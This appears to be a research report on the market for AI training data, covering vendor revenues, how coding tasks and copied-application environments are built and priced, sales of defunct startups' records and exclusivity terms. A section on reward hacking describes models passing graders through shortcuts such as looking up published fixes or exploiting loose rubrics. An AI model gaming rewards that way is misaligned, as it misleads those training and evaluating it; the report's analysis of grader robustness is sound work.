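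Contractors almost certainly receive the larger share of micro1's revenue. Inc. Russia reverses the shares, stating that micro1 itself keeps 60 to 70 per cent, but that would leave the company with $300 million to $350 million, which contradicts the net figure given in the same sentence. Sacra reports that Mercor pays its contractors the same range, 60 to 70 per cent of gross revenue.

At that share, Mercor's $614 million for the first half of 2026 becomes about $184 million to $246 million net, and its $3 billion run rate becomes $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), written by Mercor engineers, provides a rough check. It says that the company pays out over $2 million every day to more than 30,000 contractors who are active each week. The gross revenue in the leaked documents works out at about $3.4 million a day, so contractors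 received at least 59 per cent of it. That is at the bottom of Sacra's range, and the true share is somewhat higher if the daily payout is noticeably more than $2 million.

The contractors' share falls as a vendor earns more from selling finished datasets to additional customers, because it doesn't have to pay the experts to write them again. The 60 to 70 per cent figure describes an earlier mix of business, so the formula is least reliable for the newest run rates.

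Net revenue isn't profit either, because Mercor still has to pay its employees and run its software. Foody says the company spends three times as much on inference, the computing needed to run AI models, as on salaries. Brazeal and Shimozawa nevertheless describe Mercor as profitable.

Gross revenue is the right measure for estimating what laboratories spend, because the laboratory pays both the doctor's $65 and the vendor's $35. Net revenue is more informative for judging how much a vendor is worth. Sacra's *Micro1 Sells Managed Labeling Outcomes* notes that Prolific, a competitor that recruits people for research and AI training, has criticised the use of gross figures. Prolific has an interest in making its rivals look smaller, but its objection is sound when a vendor does little more than introduce experts to laboratories.

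A vendor that does more than arrange a sale can reasonably defend reporting gross figures. micro1, for example, can screen the experts, assign their tasks, check their work and handle payments in different countries, so the laboratory is buying a finished result. Similarly, under American accounting rules, a company reports the full price as revenue if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its fee if it arranges the sale. Mercor fits neither description neatly, because it manages large projects but, according to SiliconANGLE, says on its website that it charges a flat percentage fee.

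### The smaller and newer vendors

A company with a large pool of educated workers can enter this market quickly. Handshake, a 12-year-old job site for college graduates, had barely started selling AI training in early 2025. About a year later, two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its gross run rate from that business was nearly $1 billion. Fleet and Halluminate are much smaller and sell mainly environments. Sacra's *micro1* has the most recent figure for micro1, an estimate that the company's run rate reached $1 billion in October 2026.

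| Vendor | Date | Revenue | Measure | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | Gross run rate, AI training only | Two people familiar with its finances, in The Information |
| Handshake | Later in 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Gross run rate, AI training only | The same two people |
| micro1 | End of 2025 | $125 million | Run rate | Sacra |
| micro1 | August 2026 | $500 million | Gross run rate | One person familiar with its finances, relayed by Inc. Russia |
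| micro1 | October 2026 | $1 billion | Run rate | Sacra's estimate |
| Fleet | 2026 | Over $60 million | Last quarter × 4 | One person with knowledge of its funding talks, in The Information |
| Halluminate | Autumn 2026 | Over $50 million | One quarter, annualised | Its chief executive, in Inc. Russia |

Kourabi and Patel name Mechanize among the environment makers but give no revenue for it.

If Sacra's October estimate for micro1 is right, the company doubled its sales in two months. That is possible in a market growing this fast, but Sacra also gives two very different figures for Scale, so its estimates call for caution. According to Inc. Russia, micro1 has also announced that it will spend $1 billion within a year on companies' internal messages and documents, which it resells to laboratories. That is at least five times its net run rate in August. Báo Mới puts micro1's latest funding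 round at just over $100 million, at a valuation of $4 billion. To carry out the plan, micro1 would therefore need laboratories to buy the data almost as fast as it acquires it, or investors to supply far more money.

The figures for Fleet and Halluminate cover a full quarter, which makes them steadier than a single month's revenue multiplied by 12. But Fleet's figure comes from one anonymous person, who gave it while the company was raising money. The same person put Fleet's run rate at $1 million late in the previous year, so its growth started from a small base.

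Halluminate's claim of a $50 million annual run rate is more specific. Wu, its chief executive, says the figure covers work already delivered and paid for, and that the company is profitable. That rate equals $12.5 million a quarter, or about $3 million from each of the four large laboratories Wu counts as customers, if divided evenly. This is consistent with the six- and seven-figure quarterly contracts that Barber and Denain heard about. But Halluminate has only nine employees, so each would account for more than $5 million a year. Its network of outside finance specialists probably does much of the work, and their pay would then come out of the $50 million.

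The choice between gross and net revenue also changes how the vendors' valuations compare. Fleet was negotiating a valuation of around $750 million, about 12 times its run rate. Mercor's $20 billion valuation is less than seven times its gross run rate, which makes Mercor look much cheaper than Fleet. But it is 17 to 22 times Mercor's net run rate, which makes Mercor look more expensive unless Fleet also pays out a large part of its sales.

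### Gartner's much smaller market

The research firm Gartner estimates that spending on data for AI was under $1 billion in 2025 and will reach nearly $6.5 billion in 2027, according to Inc. Russia, which took the figures from Business Insider. The 2025 estimate looks too low, because Mercor had sales of about $361 million that year and Surge alone may have had sales of $1 billion.

The table below tests two possible explanations. It leaves out Scale because the company's 2025 revenue is uncertain after the Meta deal. The middle column replaces run rates with approximate sales for the year. For Handshake and micro1, the low end of the range assumes growth accelerated through 2025, and the high end assumes it was even. The last column applies the 60 to 70 per cent contractor share to all four vendors, though that share is a guess for Surge and Handshake.

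| Millions of dollars | Run rate around the end of 2025 | Approximate gross sales in 2025 | Approximate net sales in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300–400 |
| Mercor | 500 | 361 | 108–144 |
| Handshake | 550 | 100–200 | 30–80 |
| micro1 | 125 | 40–65 | 12–26 |
| Total | About 2,200 | About 1,500–1,600 | About 450–650 |

Run rates explain about half of the gap between this total and Gartner's figure. Using actual sales lowers the total from $2.2 billion to about $1.5 billion or $1.6 billion, which is still well above Gartner's figure. Adding Scale would widen the gap again.

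Gartner estimated spending, and a laboratory spends the gross amount. The four vendors together kept less than $1 billion, so using their net revenue would close the gap completely, but that explains the gap only if Gartner counted what vendors kept as spending. Nothing in Inc. Russia's account suggests that it did.

A difference in definition is more likely. Inc. Russia cites the estimate in an article about micro1's plan to buy companies' internal data, so Gartner may have counted licences for existing data and left out payments for expert work, perhaps as a service. In that case, its figure and the vendors' sales would measure largely different things. Rapid growth from a small base would also make sense for a market in data licences. micro1's chief revenue officer, William Almeida, describes the trade in internal data as still at an early stage, and his company's planned purchases alone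 would exceed everything Gartner counted for 2025. Without Gartner's definition, this is a guess, and the estimate may simply be too low.

Gartner's forecast of $6.5 billion for 2027 raises a similar problem. The latest reported gross run rates of Mercor, Handshake, Surge and micro1 add up to between $5.5 billion and $6 billion. If the forecast covered the same purchases, these four companies would reach it by growing less than a fifth, yet Mercor's run rate has risen more than sixfold since September 2025.

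The vendors' total is also an imperfect measure of laboratory spending. Some of the money comes from other customers. Scale, for example, also sells to governments and industrial companies, according to heise online. Some payments may be counted twice, because when a labelling company hires engineers through micro1 and bills a laboratory for their work, both vendors can include the same wages in gross revenue. The total also excludes smaller vendors and laboratories' in-house work.

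Even so, the total helps check OpenAI's reported plan to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025. If all of that had gone to these four vendors, it would have made up almost two-thirds of their sales, with only $500 million to $600 million coming from all other customers combined. That seems too little, given how much Anthropic and Google also buy. OpenAI probably spent part of the money on its own staff or with other suppliers, or spent less than it planned.

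### Environments and expert labour in one figure

None of these revenue figures shows how much laboratories pay for environments alone. Mercor's $3 billion covers experts, rubrics, evaluations and, since it bought Deeptune, simulated software. micro1 also sells expert evaluations, simulated workplaces and videos of household work for training robots. When one of these companies sells a simulated law firm with lawyers to write the cases, its revenue figure combines the price of the software with the lawyers' pay.

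A rough estimate of the specialist environment makers' combined revenue, which is only part of the market, is $300 million to $500 million a year. The lower figure assumes that a typical startup among the 35 or so in Kourabi and Patel's count has three customers, each paying $500,000 a quarter. Nearly all of the startups had three customers or fewer, and $500,000 was the top of the range that one laboratory researcher had seen. A typical company would then earn $6 million a year, and 33 such companies, plus the $110 million reported for Fleet and Halluminate together, would bring the total to about $300 million. If the typical contract is worth $1 million a quarter instead, the total is about $500 million.

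Either amount is less than a tenth of the four large vendors' combined gross run rate. Assuming three customers each probably makes the estimate too high for the many startups that have only one. But the estimate also leaves out the environments that Mercor, Scale, Turing and the other large vendors build themselves, which could easily be worth more than everything the specialists sell.

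## How environments and expert tasks are made and priced

A program can create a training task for a few cents by planting a bug in public code, but laboratories usually pay vendors $200 to $2,000 per task, according to Barber and Denain. Much of the difference in price comes from how much of the making and checking can be automated. Coding tasks need the least human work. Copies of applications need engineers to build the software, and tasks in fields like law or finance need specialists at almost every step.

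### Coding tasks from public repositories

Vendors keep their methods private, but researchers have published several ways of producing coding tasks in bulk, and Kourabi and Patel expect laboratories to use similar automation. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed descriptions of a method, which starts with pull requests, programmers' proposals to change a project's code. A suitable pull request already contains most of what a task needs: a link to an issue (a written report of the problem), a fix, and tests that show whether the fix works.

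The team collected about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories, mostly written in Python and with licences that allow reuse. It kept accepted pull requests that resolved a single issue, changed between one and 15 files, and added or changed tests. About 153,400 remained.

The next job was to get the code in each repository running. Old code often fails on a new machine because it needs particular versions of other software. A language model read each repository's setup files and wrote an installation recipe. If the installation failed, the model used the error messages to correct the recipe. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in only 31 per cent of repositories.

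The team then ran the pull request's tests before and after applying the programmer's fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, and every test had to pass after it. Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty list. A test that supplies an empty list should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, while a test with an ordinary list should pass both times. If the empty-list test passes on the old code, it doesn't detect the bug. If it fails on the new code, even a correct solution would score zero.

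After this check, 21,336 tasks were left, or 14 per cent of the candidates and 4.7 per cent of the original pull requests.

The check shows that the tests accept one known fix, but they may still reject a different fix that is just as good. To find such problems, the team trained a model to predict how people would rate each task. It judged whether the tests were fair with 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. For the clarity of the issue report, it reached 79 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the same guessing method. The model's labels are not accurate enough to replace a human check.

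Later work has extended this kind of search to more projects. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a set of tasks drawn from 5,200 repositories, compared with about 3,500 for SWE-rebench. But each pull request still yields at most one task, and most yield none.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order of work by getting a project running first and then planting many bugs in it. For each of 128 popular Python projects, an AI agent installed the latest version and ran its tests, and a person spent about eight minutes on the remaining manual steps. The team then generated possible bugs, reran the tests and kept only the bugs that made at least one previously passing test fail. The original code serves as the solution, and a language model writes an issue report in the style of a user's complaint.

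The table compares four ways of making the bugs. For the last column, the team trained a small model on 507 successful attempts at each method's tasks. The team then measured how many problems the model solved in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs that people have checked.

| How the bug is made | Candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Benchmark problems solved after training |
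|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a fault to a function | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 8.8% |
| A program changes the code by fixed rules, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | Nil | 8.6% |
| A model undoes an earlier pull request | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 9.2% |

The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so the only clear difference is that asking a model to add faults, the cheapest way of using one, produced the least useful tasks. Simple rule-based changes cost nothing and did about as well as the expensive methods.

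The set of 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. The $1,360 included issue reports for only 10,000 of the bugs. Reports for the rest would have added about $1,000, bringing the total to about five cents a task.

Laboratories still pay for expensive coding tasks because most of these cheap ones are small repairs. The median planted bug involves five lines of code. A founder told Barber and Denain that demand had moved towards environments that resemble a software engineer's job, with GitHub, a code editor and Linear, a program for tracking work. Tests also measure only part of what makes code good, since one passing solution can be better designed than another. According to seanzcai, by January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve most contractor-made coding tasks on its first attempt.

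*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to make planted bugs more realistic by training a model on real fixes in reverse. The model learns to turn corrected code back into faulty code, and can then plant similar bugs elsewhere. In comparisons, bugs from the model's two versions were judged more likely to occur in real development in 55.9 and 61.2 per cent of cases.

### Copied applications

A copied application needs an interface for the model to use and a back end that stores data and carries out actions. Kourabi and Patel report that vendors hire overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. The back end has to match the interface, so if the model clicks a button to cancel an order, the order must change in the database and appear as cancelled on every other page.

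HUD, a company that makes tools for this work, puts an application in a container and adds a layer that translates between the application and the model. When the model issues a command to click a point or type text, this layer carries out the action and returns the result. A laboratory can run many copies of the container at once. Each task consists of a prompt, setup conditions and criteria for success.

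Suppose the application is a copy of an online shop and the task is to refund a damaged lamp from a customer's latest order. The setup loads a database that contains the customer, the order and thousands of other records. The model searches, clicks and types until it stops. The grader can then inspect only the final state, meaning the data stored in the application when the model stops. It checks that the database contains one refund, for the price of the lamp, against the right order. It should also check that nothing else has changed, because otherwise a model could refund other orders too and still pass.

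Some tasks don't change the database. If a model has to look up companies' growth rates in a copy of Bloomberg's financial data terminal, the grader checks the figures the model reports. If it has to build a pivot table in a copy of Excel, the grader compares the table with a reference solution.

The application has to return to the same starting state before each attempt. If the task is to issue a refund and the refund from an earlier attempt is still in the database, the next attempt could pass without doing anything, which would make comparisons between attempts meaningless. seanzcai adds that tools should behave as predictably as possible, because an unstable environment introduces random variation into the scores.

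Vendors can combine copied applications to make longer tasks. In one of Kourabi and Patel's examples, a model works in a code editor with a browser and a copy of Slack. Halfway through, it receives a Slack message asking it to change the feature it is building. They note that Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to copy.

### Expert tasks and rubrics

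One task in Halluminate's published finance test shows why vendors need practitioners. The model must prepare amendments to a services contract using 160 files from a data room (the shared store of documents in a business deal), 21 emails in nine threads and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the model must find the latest instructions and leave the unaffected clauses alone. Inc. Russia reports that models left out necessary changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information. The best of the seven models tested averaged 51 per cent across all 88 tasks.

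To make a training task of this kind, an expert writes the prompt, gathers or invents the files, and then writes a reference solution, in this case a correctly amended contract. Writing the solution confirms that the files contain enough information to do the job and gives the expert a basis for the rubric.

A rubric for this task might give three points for using the final fee, three for the new delivery date, two for preserving the liability clause and two for removing a term that the parties had dropped. If one attempt earns seven points out of ten and another earns four, the model can learn from the difference. A pass-or-fail grader would give both zero because neither contract is fully correct. But the criteria have to be specific. A grading model can check whether the contract contains the fee from the last meeting, but if the only criterion is that the contract reflects the deal, the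 grading model may give credit to almost any fluent draft.

Someone then has to review the work. A second expert can try the task without seeing the solution, which helps to separate hard tasks from impossible ones. seanzcai describes a process in which operations staff review the experts' work and machine-learning engineers check the operations staff's work. seanzcai considers this inefficient and thinks vendors should automate more of it. seanzcai also warns against letting people who don't know the field decide what earns a reward, so adding reviewers may not help if none of them knows the subject.

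The founder of one vendor told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality is hard. A researcher at a smaller laboratory worried that contractors would use language models to do the work. Low hourly pay gives contractors a reason to take such shortcuts, and seanzcai calls people the leading experts in reward hacking, "especially when they're paid $20/hr".

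### Setting the difficulty

Because a task gives no training signal when every attempt gets the same score, a vendor needs to know how likely the buyer's model is to succeed at least once. If each rollout passes with probability *p*, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* rollouts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a pass rate of 2 per cent, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 73 per cent with 64 rollouts and 92 per cent with 128. The table shows how quickly this chance falls with harder tasks or fewer rollouts.

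| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% | 98% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. These requirements are similar but not equivalent, since a task with a pass rate of 1 per cent would miss the first but have a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 rollouts.

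One interviewee suggested that a laboratory might discard a task as too easy once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. Such a task still usually produces both successes and failures, since even with only eight rollouts, all of them would pass just 6 per cent of the time. The laboratory would probably drop it because the model has little left to learn from it and the same computing could go to a harder task. Yang and colleagues found a related effect in supervised training, where repeated examples of easily solved tasks made their model worse, so they used at most three successful attempts at any one task.

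Buyers also want tasks of varying difficulty. One suggestion to Barber and Denain was to mix tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it may begin to solve some that it previously could not.

Difficulty alone is therefore a poor selling point. seanzcai argues that a task is worth training on if a model never solves it in one try but solves it 30 per cent of the time when given 30 tries, and that a task the model never solves in 200 tries is a benchmark rather than a training task. For a single task, 30 per cent in 30 tries implies a pass rate of about 1.2 per cent per try, which is below the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. Nor do 200 failures prove that a task is useless, because a model with a true pass rate of 1 per cent would fail all 200 tries about 13 per cent of the time.

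Tasks calibrated to challenge a model also become too easy as models improve. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that environments must become about twice as difficult every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, according to Inc. Russia. At that rate, tasks would be eight to 16 times as difficult after two years. Wu does not define difficulty, which could mean the number of steps, the time a person would need or the failure rate. His company also benefits if laboratories believe they have to keep buying. Still, laboratories do have to replace tasks as their models improve, though they can often run the harder ones in software they already own.

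### What a task costs and what a faulty one wastes

The best-supported price is $200 to $2,000 per task, a range that a founder and a researcher at a smaller laboratory both gave Barber and Denain. In rare cases, an especially complex software-engineering task costs $20,000. The evidence for environment prices is thinner. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price of a website copy at $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost several times more.

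Tasks can cost more than the software they run in. A laboratory that orders 300 tasks at $1,000 each pays $300,000, which is the price of the Slack copy and 15 times the price of an ordinary website copy.

The computing needed to train on tasks can cost more than the tasks themselves. Mechanize estimates this computing at $2,400 per task. At that rate, a laboratory that buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each spends $1 million on the tasks and another $2.4 million on training. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, it wastes $300,000 of the purchase price and $720,000 of the computing. The laboratory has then spent $3.4 million to get 700 usable tasks, or about $4,860 each.

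If a more careful vendor cut the share of broken tasks to 5 per cent, the laboratory could pay it about $2,200 a task without spending more on each usable one. A buyer might therefore pay more than twice as much for tasks that look the same in a catalogue.

### Reward hacking

Some broken tasks do more harm than wasting money. If a correct answer always fails, the model learns nothing, and if a wrong answer passes, training makes the wrong behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was supposed to require. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important sign of quality, and one said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved".

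Each way of making tasks can let a model pass without doing the task as intended. A model can search the web for a published fix to a coding problem. In a copy of an online shop, a model asked to refund a lamp can refund the whole order and still pass if the grader checks only that the lamp was refunded. Under a loose rubric, a confident memo can pass by mentioning every expected topic, even if its conclusion is wrong. seanzcai expects more of these problems in fields where people disagree about what counts as a correct answer, or where examples of checked work are scarce.

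Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to shortcuts. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task and the only one that passes uses a shortcut. The average score is about 0.016, so the simplest version of GRPO gives the shortcut a value of 0.984 and each of the 63 failures a value of -0.016. The shortcut has a large influence on the update because nothing else succeeded. A pass rate of 1.6 per cent suggests a difficult but learnable task whether or not the success was honest, so someone has to read the successful attempts to detect the shortcut.

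The before-and-after check in SWE-rebench ensures only that the unchanged code fails the tests and the programmer's fix passes them. A model can produce thousands of other changes, and the tests may accept some that don't fix the bug. A founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against reward hacking. Models had become less likely to exploit such faults over the previous year, but buyers still treated the problem as a top priority.

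### Code and records from real companies

When a task uses private code, a model cannot look up a published fix and is unlikely to have seen the code in pre-training. Kourabi and Patel believe demand is high enough for buyers to acquire defunct startups just for their private repositories. A laboratory could turn a repository's past pull requests into tasks and then plant further bugs in the same code.

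Some companies that help startups close down now arrange these sales. SimpleClosure offers code, documentation and tests to AI laboratories and other buyers through its Asset Hub service. It also sells workspace data, such as emails, documents and chat messages. Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, relays a Forbes report that SimpleClosure had arranged nearly 100 sales in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. By October 2026 the total had passed 150, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for his cryptocurrency startup's code and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data.

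Buyers value code by how many useful tasks they could make from, say, 100,000 lines, according to Nick Heiner, who leads environment work at Surge. VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026), which reports his explanation, adds that buyers' offers vary widely. SWE-smith, for example, produced about 390 tasks per project, and at that yield a $25,000 repository would cost about $64 per task. But SWE-smith used popular projects with working tests. If a startup's $25,000 repository supported only 25 good tasks, the code alone would cost $1,000 per task.

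Workplace records are harder to turn into tasks, because a Slack conversation has no equivalent of a failing test. They are mainly used to make simulations more realistic. An invented company's records may include dates that don't exist, and its employees may agree too readily. Heiner looks for records of disagreements and difficult decisions, and says that one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined. Ali Ansari, the chief executive of micro1, similarly says in Futurism's *Whale Fall* that model companies need the noise of real workplaces to test their models accurately. His company sells a simulated holding company in which agents can practise.

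Heiner and Ansari both work for companies that buy such records, and the evidence for their claims is limited. Newsroom America reports that no company has released tests comparing training on real records with the alternatives. The lack of published tests helps explain why offers differ so much.

Citi and Hercules are financing micro1's plan to spend $1 billion on company data within a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reports that micro1 says it pays $100,000 to $2 million for the data of one mid-sized company. At those prices, $1 billion would buy the data of 500 to 10,000 companies.

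It may be possible to find that many sellers. In *Don't Delete Your Old Slack* (Small, 2026), Ansari says that about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore a sale, but smaller companies rarely have enough data to qualify. Inc. Russia names sellers including VanHack, a recruitment company that handed over its Slack messages, customer database, internal documentation and data from Google's office services. VanHack had also received an offer from Mercor. MyPortal Marketing, a marketing agency, sold design files and checklists. Neither seller disclosed the price.

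micro1 uses the material in several ways. It can remove private details from a company's records and license them to a laboratory. It can also freeze the records at a certain date and supply them as an environment, so that a model starts with the same emails, documents and unfinished work that an employee would have had that day. In a third arrangement, micro1 gives the company an unfinished AI agent and collects feedback on its work.

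Other buyers have made other kinds of company offers in a similar range. Palazzolo's *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* describes how micro1 approached the head of a heating and ventilation company. According to DonanımHaber's *İnternette veri tükendi, yapay zekâ e-postalara yöneldi*, the software startup Warmly received four offers of up to $300,000 for employees' emails and meeting notes after it agreed to sell itself to HubSpot, and refused them all. The same article reports that transactions through Protege, a data broker, rose from $30 million in one year to at least $100 million the next.

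In August 2026 Google made a much larger bid for the records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt carrier. It outbid Mercor with an offer of $10 million for data that included 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, or less than two cents a message. Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1* and onlinesafety's *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* report that micro1 later offered $12.5 million. Small wrote in November that Spirit had reportedly sold the data for about $10 million. That price suggests that Google's bid prevailed, but Small's article doesn't name the buyer.

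The flight attendants' union objected to the Spirit sale on privacy grounds. Sellers and brokers generally promise to remove names and other identifying details, but Ansari admits that the process isn't foolproof. Inc. Russia notes that the employees who wrote the messages are unlikely to be paid or have a say in the sale. Micro1's revenue chief says that a company's data is worth less without its Slack, email or customer records, so removing the most sensitive records would also lower the price. The law may also limit what a failed company can sell. SpaceX has discussed buying defunct startups' customer records to train its Grok models, but a company in Europe cannot sell data that it never had the right to sell, as Constantin (2026) points out in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*.

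## Contract terms, exclusivity and resale to rival laboratories

Copying a finished task or environment costs a vendor almost nothing, so a laboratory that orders one has to decide how much it matters if rivals can buy it too. The vendor has to decide what to charge for exclusivity. Outsiders know about the contracts mainly from interviews, an offer on Surge's website and reporting on sales to Chinese laboratories.

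### Contract sizes, delivery and acceptance

One founder told Barber and Denain that contracts were often worth seven figures a quarter or more. A researcher at a smaller laboratory had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000 but didn't say what period they covered, and said the amount varied a lot with the number of tasks. The founder may have reported larger contracts because his or her customers were richer. At the usual $200 to $2,000 a task, the contracts the researcher described would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks.

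Chinese orders seem similar in size. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a 虎嗅网 article on China's data trade, reports that single orders of one million to more than ten million yuan (about $150,000 to more than $1.5 million) have become routine.

Anthropic and OpenAI spend "$10M+ for single environments" and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total, according to a digest by bayesiansapien (2026) of observations by Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. The yearly total is plausible next to the other estimates, but the price of a single environment is hard to reconcile with the $300,000 that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for a good copy of Slack. Even at five times that price, the software would cost $1.5 million, and the other $8.5 million would have to pay for something else, such as 4,250 tasks at $2,000 each. The $10 million figure may describe a large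 project, since people in the trade often use "environment" for a whole collection of tasks.

Kourabi and Patel describe copied websites as one-time purchases, which the laboratory keeps and reuses for later models. A vendor therefore can't easily sell the same material to the same customer twice. 虎嗅网 reports that a laboratory may also turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying them itself. Once a vendor has covered one branch of law, the customer's next order is for another. To keep growing, the vendor has to make something new or find another buyer for what it already has.

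A vendor's delivery format affects how easily it can resell its work to another buyer. A sandbox framework of the kind Anthropic reportedly requires typically fixes how an environment starts and resets, how the model's actions reach it and how the grader returns a score. This lets a laboratory run the work of a dozen vendors without rewriting any of it. But a vendor that has built for one customer's framework may have to adapt the product before a second customer can use it, which adds to the cost of resale. Public formats reduce this problem. Surge, for example, advertises its coding tasks as compatible with SWE-bench.

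Customers in China normally pay an agreed amount per task or per project, according to 虎嗅网. The vendor bases its quote on what the experts would earn for similar work and how long the job will take. It then pays the experts and its own production team from the customer's payment.

Before accepting a delivery, a laboratory can test a sample of the tasks on another expert or on its own model. These checks can find broken tasks, but they can't show whether training on the good ones will improve the model. To find that out, the laboratory needs to run an ablation, which means training one version of the model with the new data and another without it, then comparing the results. 虎嗅网 reports that laboratories have begun to run ablations and calculate the return on what they buy, and that they have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be poor. Because an ablation can only happen after delivery,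 the laboratory may have no remedy except to stop buying from that vendor, unless the contract makes payment depend on the result.

### Paying only if the model improves

Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* presents a catalogue of finished datasets and environments. Laboratories in Surge's Trusted Program can train on a full dataset, evaluate the resulting model and pay only if it improves on "the metrics that matter". Surge doesn't publish the price, the size of improvement that triggers payment or the conditions for joining the programme.

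The offer moves part of the risk from the laboratory to Surge. In the earlier example, a laboratory buys 1,000 tasks for $1 million and spends $2.4 million on computing to train on them. If the data turns out to be useless, the laboratory loses both sums under an ordinary purchase. Under Surge's offer it loses only the money spent on computing, so Surge bears less than a third of the total loss. Surge's share would be larger if the laboratory could find out whether the data is useful with a smaller training run.

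Surge also relies on the laboratory's honesty, since the laboratory does the evaluation. It could understate the improvement or credit it to something else that changed in the same training run. An ablation would settle such a dispute, but it would require a second run. A laboratory that declines to pay has still learned which kinds of task help its model, even if it deletes the data. These risks probably explain why Surge limits the offer to laboratories it trusts.

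A vendor can afford such terms on a finished dataset because it has already paid the experts. If a trial fails, Surge loses the time it spent on support and, at worst, a sale. A vendor that offered the same terms on custom work would have to pay experts for months before knowing whether it would earn anything. If its data helped only half of its customers, it would also have to charge double to earn the same on average. Payment by result suits existing products much better than new ones, so Surge's offer shows little about how laboratories pay for custom work, which makes up much of the trade. The offer is also fairly weak evidence that the data is good, because Surge loses so little when a trial fails.

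### The price of exclusivity

An exclusive contract bars the vendor from supplying the same tasks or environments to another buyer. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories may pay up to four to five times as much for exclusivity, though it could be repeating Barber and Denain's figure.

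The seller's side of the decision is simple arithmetic. If the open price is *p* and an exclusive contract costs *k* times as much, the vendor earns *kp* from one exclusive sale and *np* from *n* open sales. If copies cost nothing, the two are equal when:

n = k

At the reported premium, one exclusive sale is worth four or five open ones, so a vendor should prefer the exclusive contract unless it expects more buyers than that at the open price.

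Real sales favour exclusivity more than this does, because adapting and supporting each copy costs money and later buyers may pay less as the product ages. The table shows how many open sales a vendor would need to match one exclusive sale under different assumptions.

| Open sales needed to match one exclusive sale | Exclusive at 4 times the open price | Exclusive at 5 times the open price |
|---|---|---|
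| Copies cost nothing | 4 | 5 |
| Each delivery costs 20% of the open price | 5 | 6 |
| Each buyer pays 20% less than the one before | 8 | Never reached |

An exclusive contract also brings in the money at once, while a company selling without exclusivity may never find a fourth or fifth customer. This matters most to small companies. Nearly all environment startups have three customers or fewer, and Kourabi and Patel wrote that most of the startups they named sold their environments through exclusive contracts. A startup that could find only three buyers would earn more from one exclusive sale at four times the non-exclusive price. Mercor, which has more than 100 customers, has much more reason to keep its right to resell.

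The premium for exclusivity doesn't by itself measure how much laboratories value secrecy. Suppose a dataset costs $100,000 on open terms and $450,000 on exclusive ones. If the vendor expected to sell it four or five times, the higher price only replaces the sales it gives up, and the laboratory may value secrecy at far more than that. If the vendor expected only two buyers, it should have accepted anything over $200,000, and the remaining $250,000 reflects what the laboratory was willing to pay to keep the data from its rivals. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how many open sales the vendor expected, and neither founder gave that number.

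The comparison may also be between different goods. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 虎嗅网 that laboratories and vendors design some datasets together for a single customer. Contracts for other datasets allow delivery to several customers, whose orders together cover the cost of the experts, software and reviewing. If laboratories mostly ask for exclusivity on custom work, part of the premium pays for design and for production costs that no other customer shares.

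An exclusive contract may also need to last only a short time. ChinaTalk points out that a product loses value as models improve, until a laboratory might as well have a strong existing model generate examples. A year of exclusivity could therefore cover most of a dataset's useful life. None of the people who described the premium said how long exclusivity lasts, so "exclusive" might mean anything from a six-month head start to a promise with no end date.

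### Selling the same dataset again

Vendors use the term "off-the-shelf dataset" for a finished product that they license to any number of buyers. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts micro1's gross margin on such products at up to 80 to 90 per cent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct production costs, which here are mainly the experts' pay.

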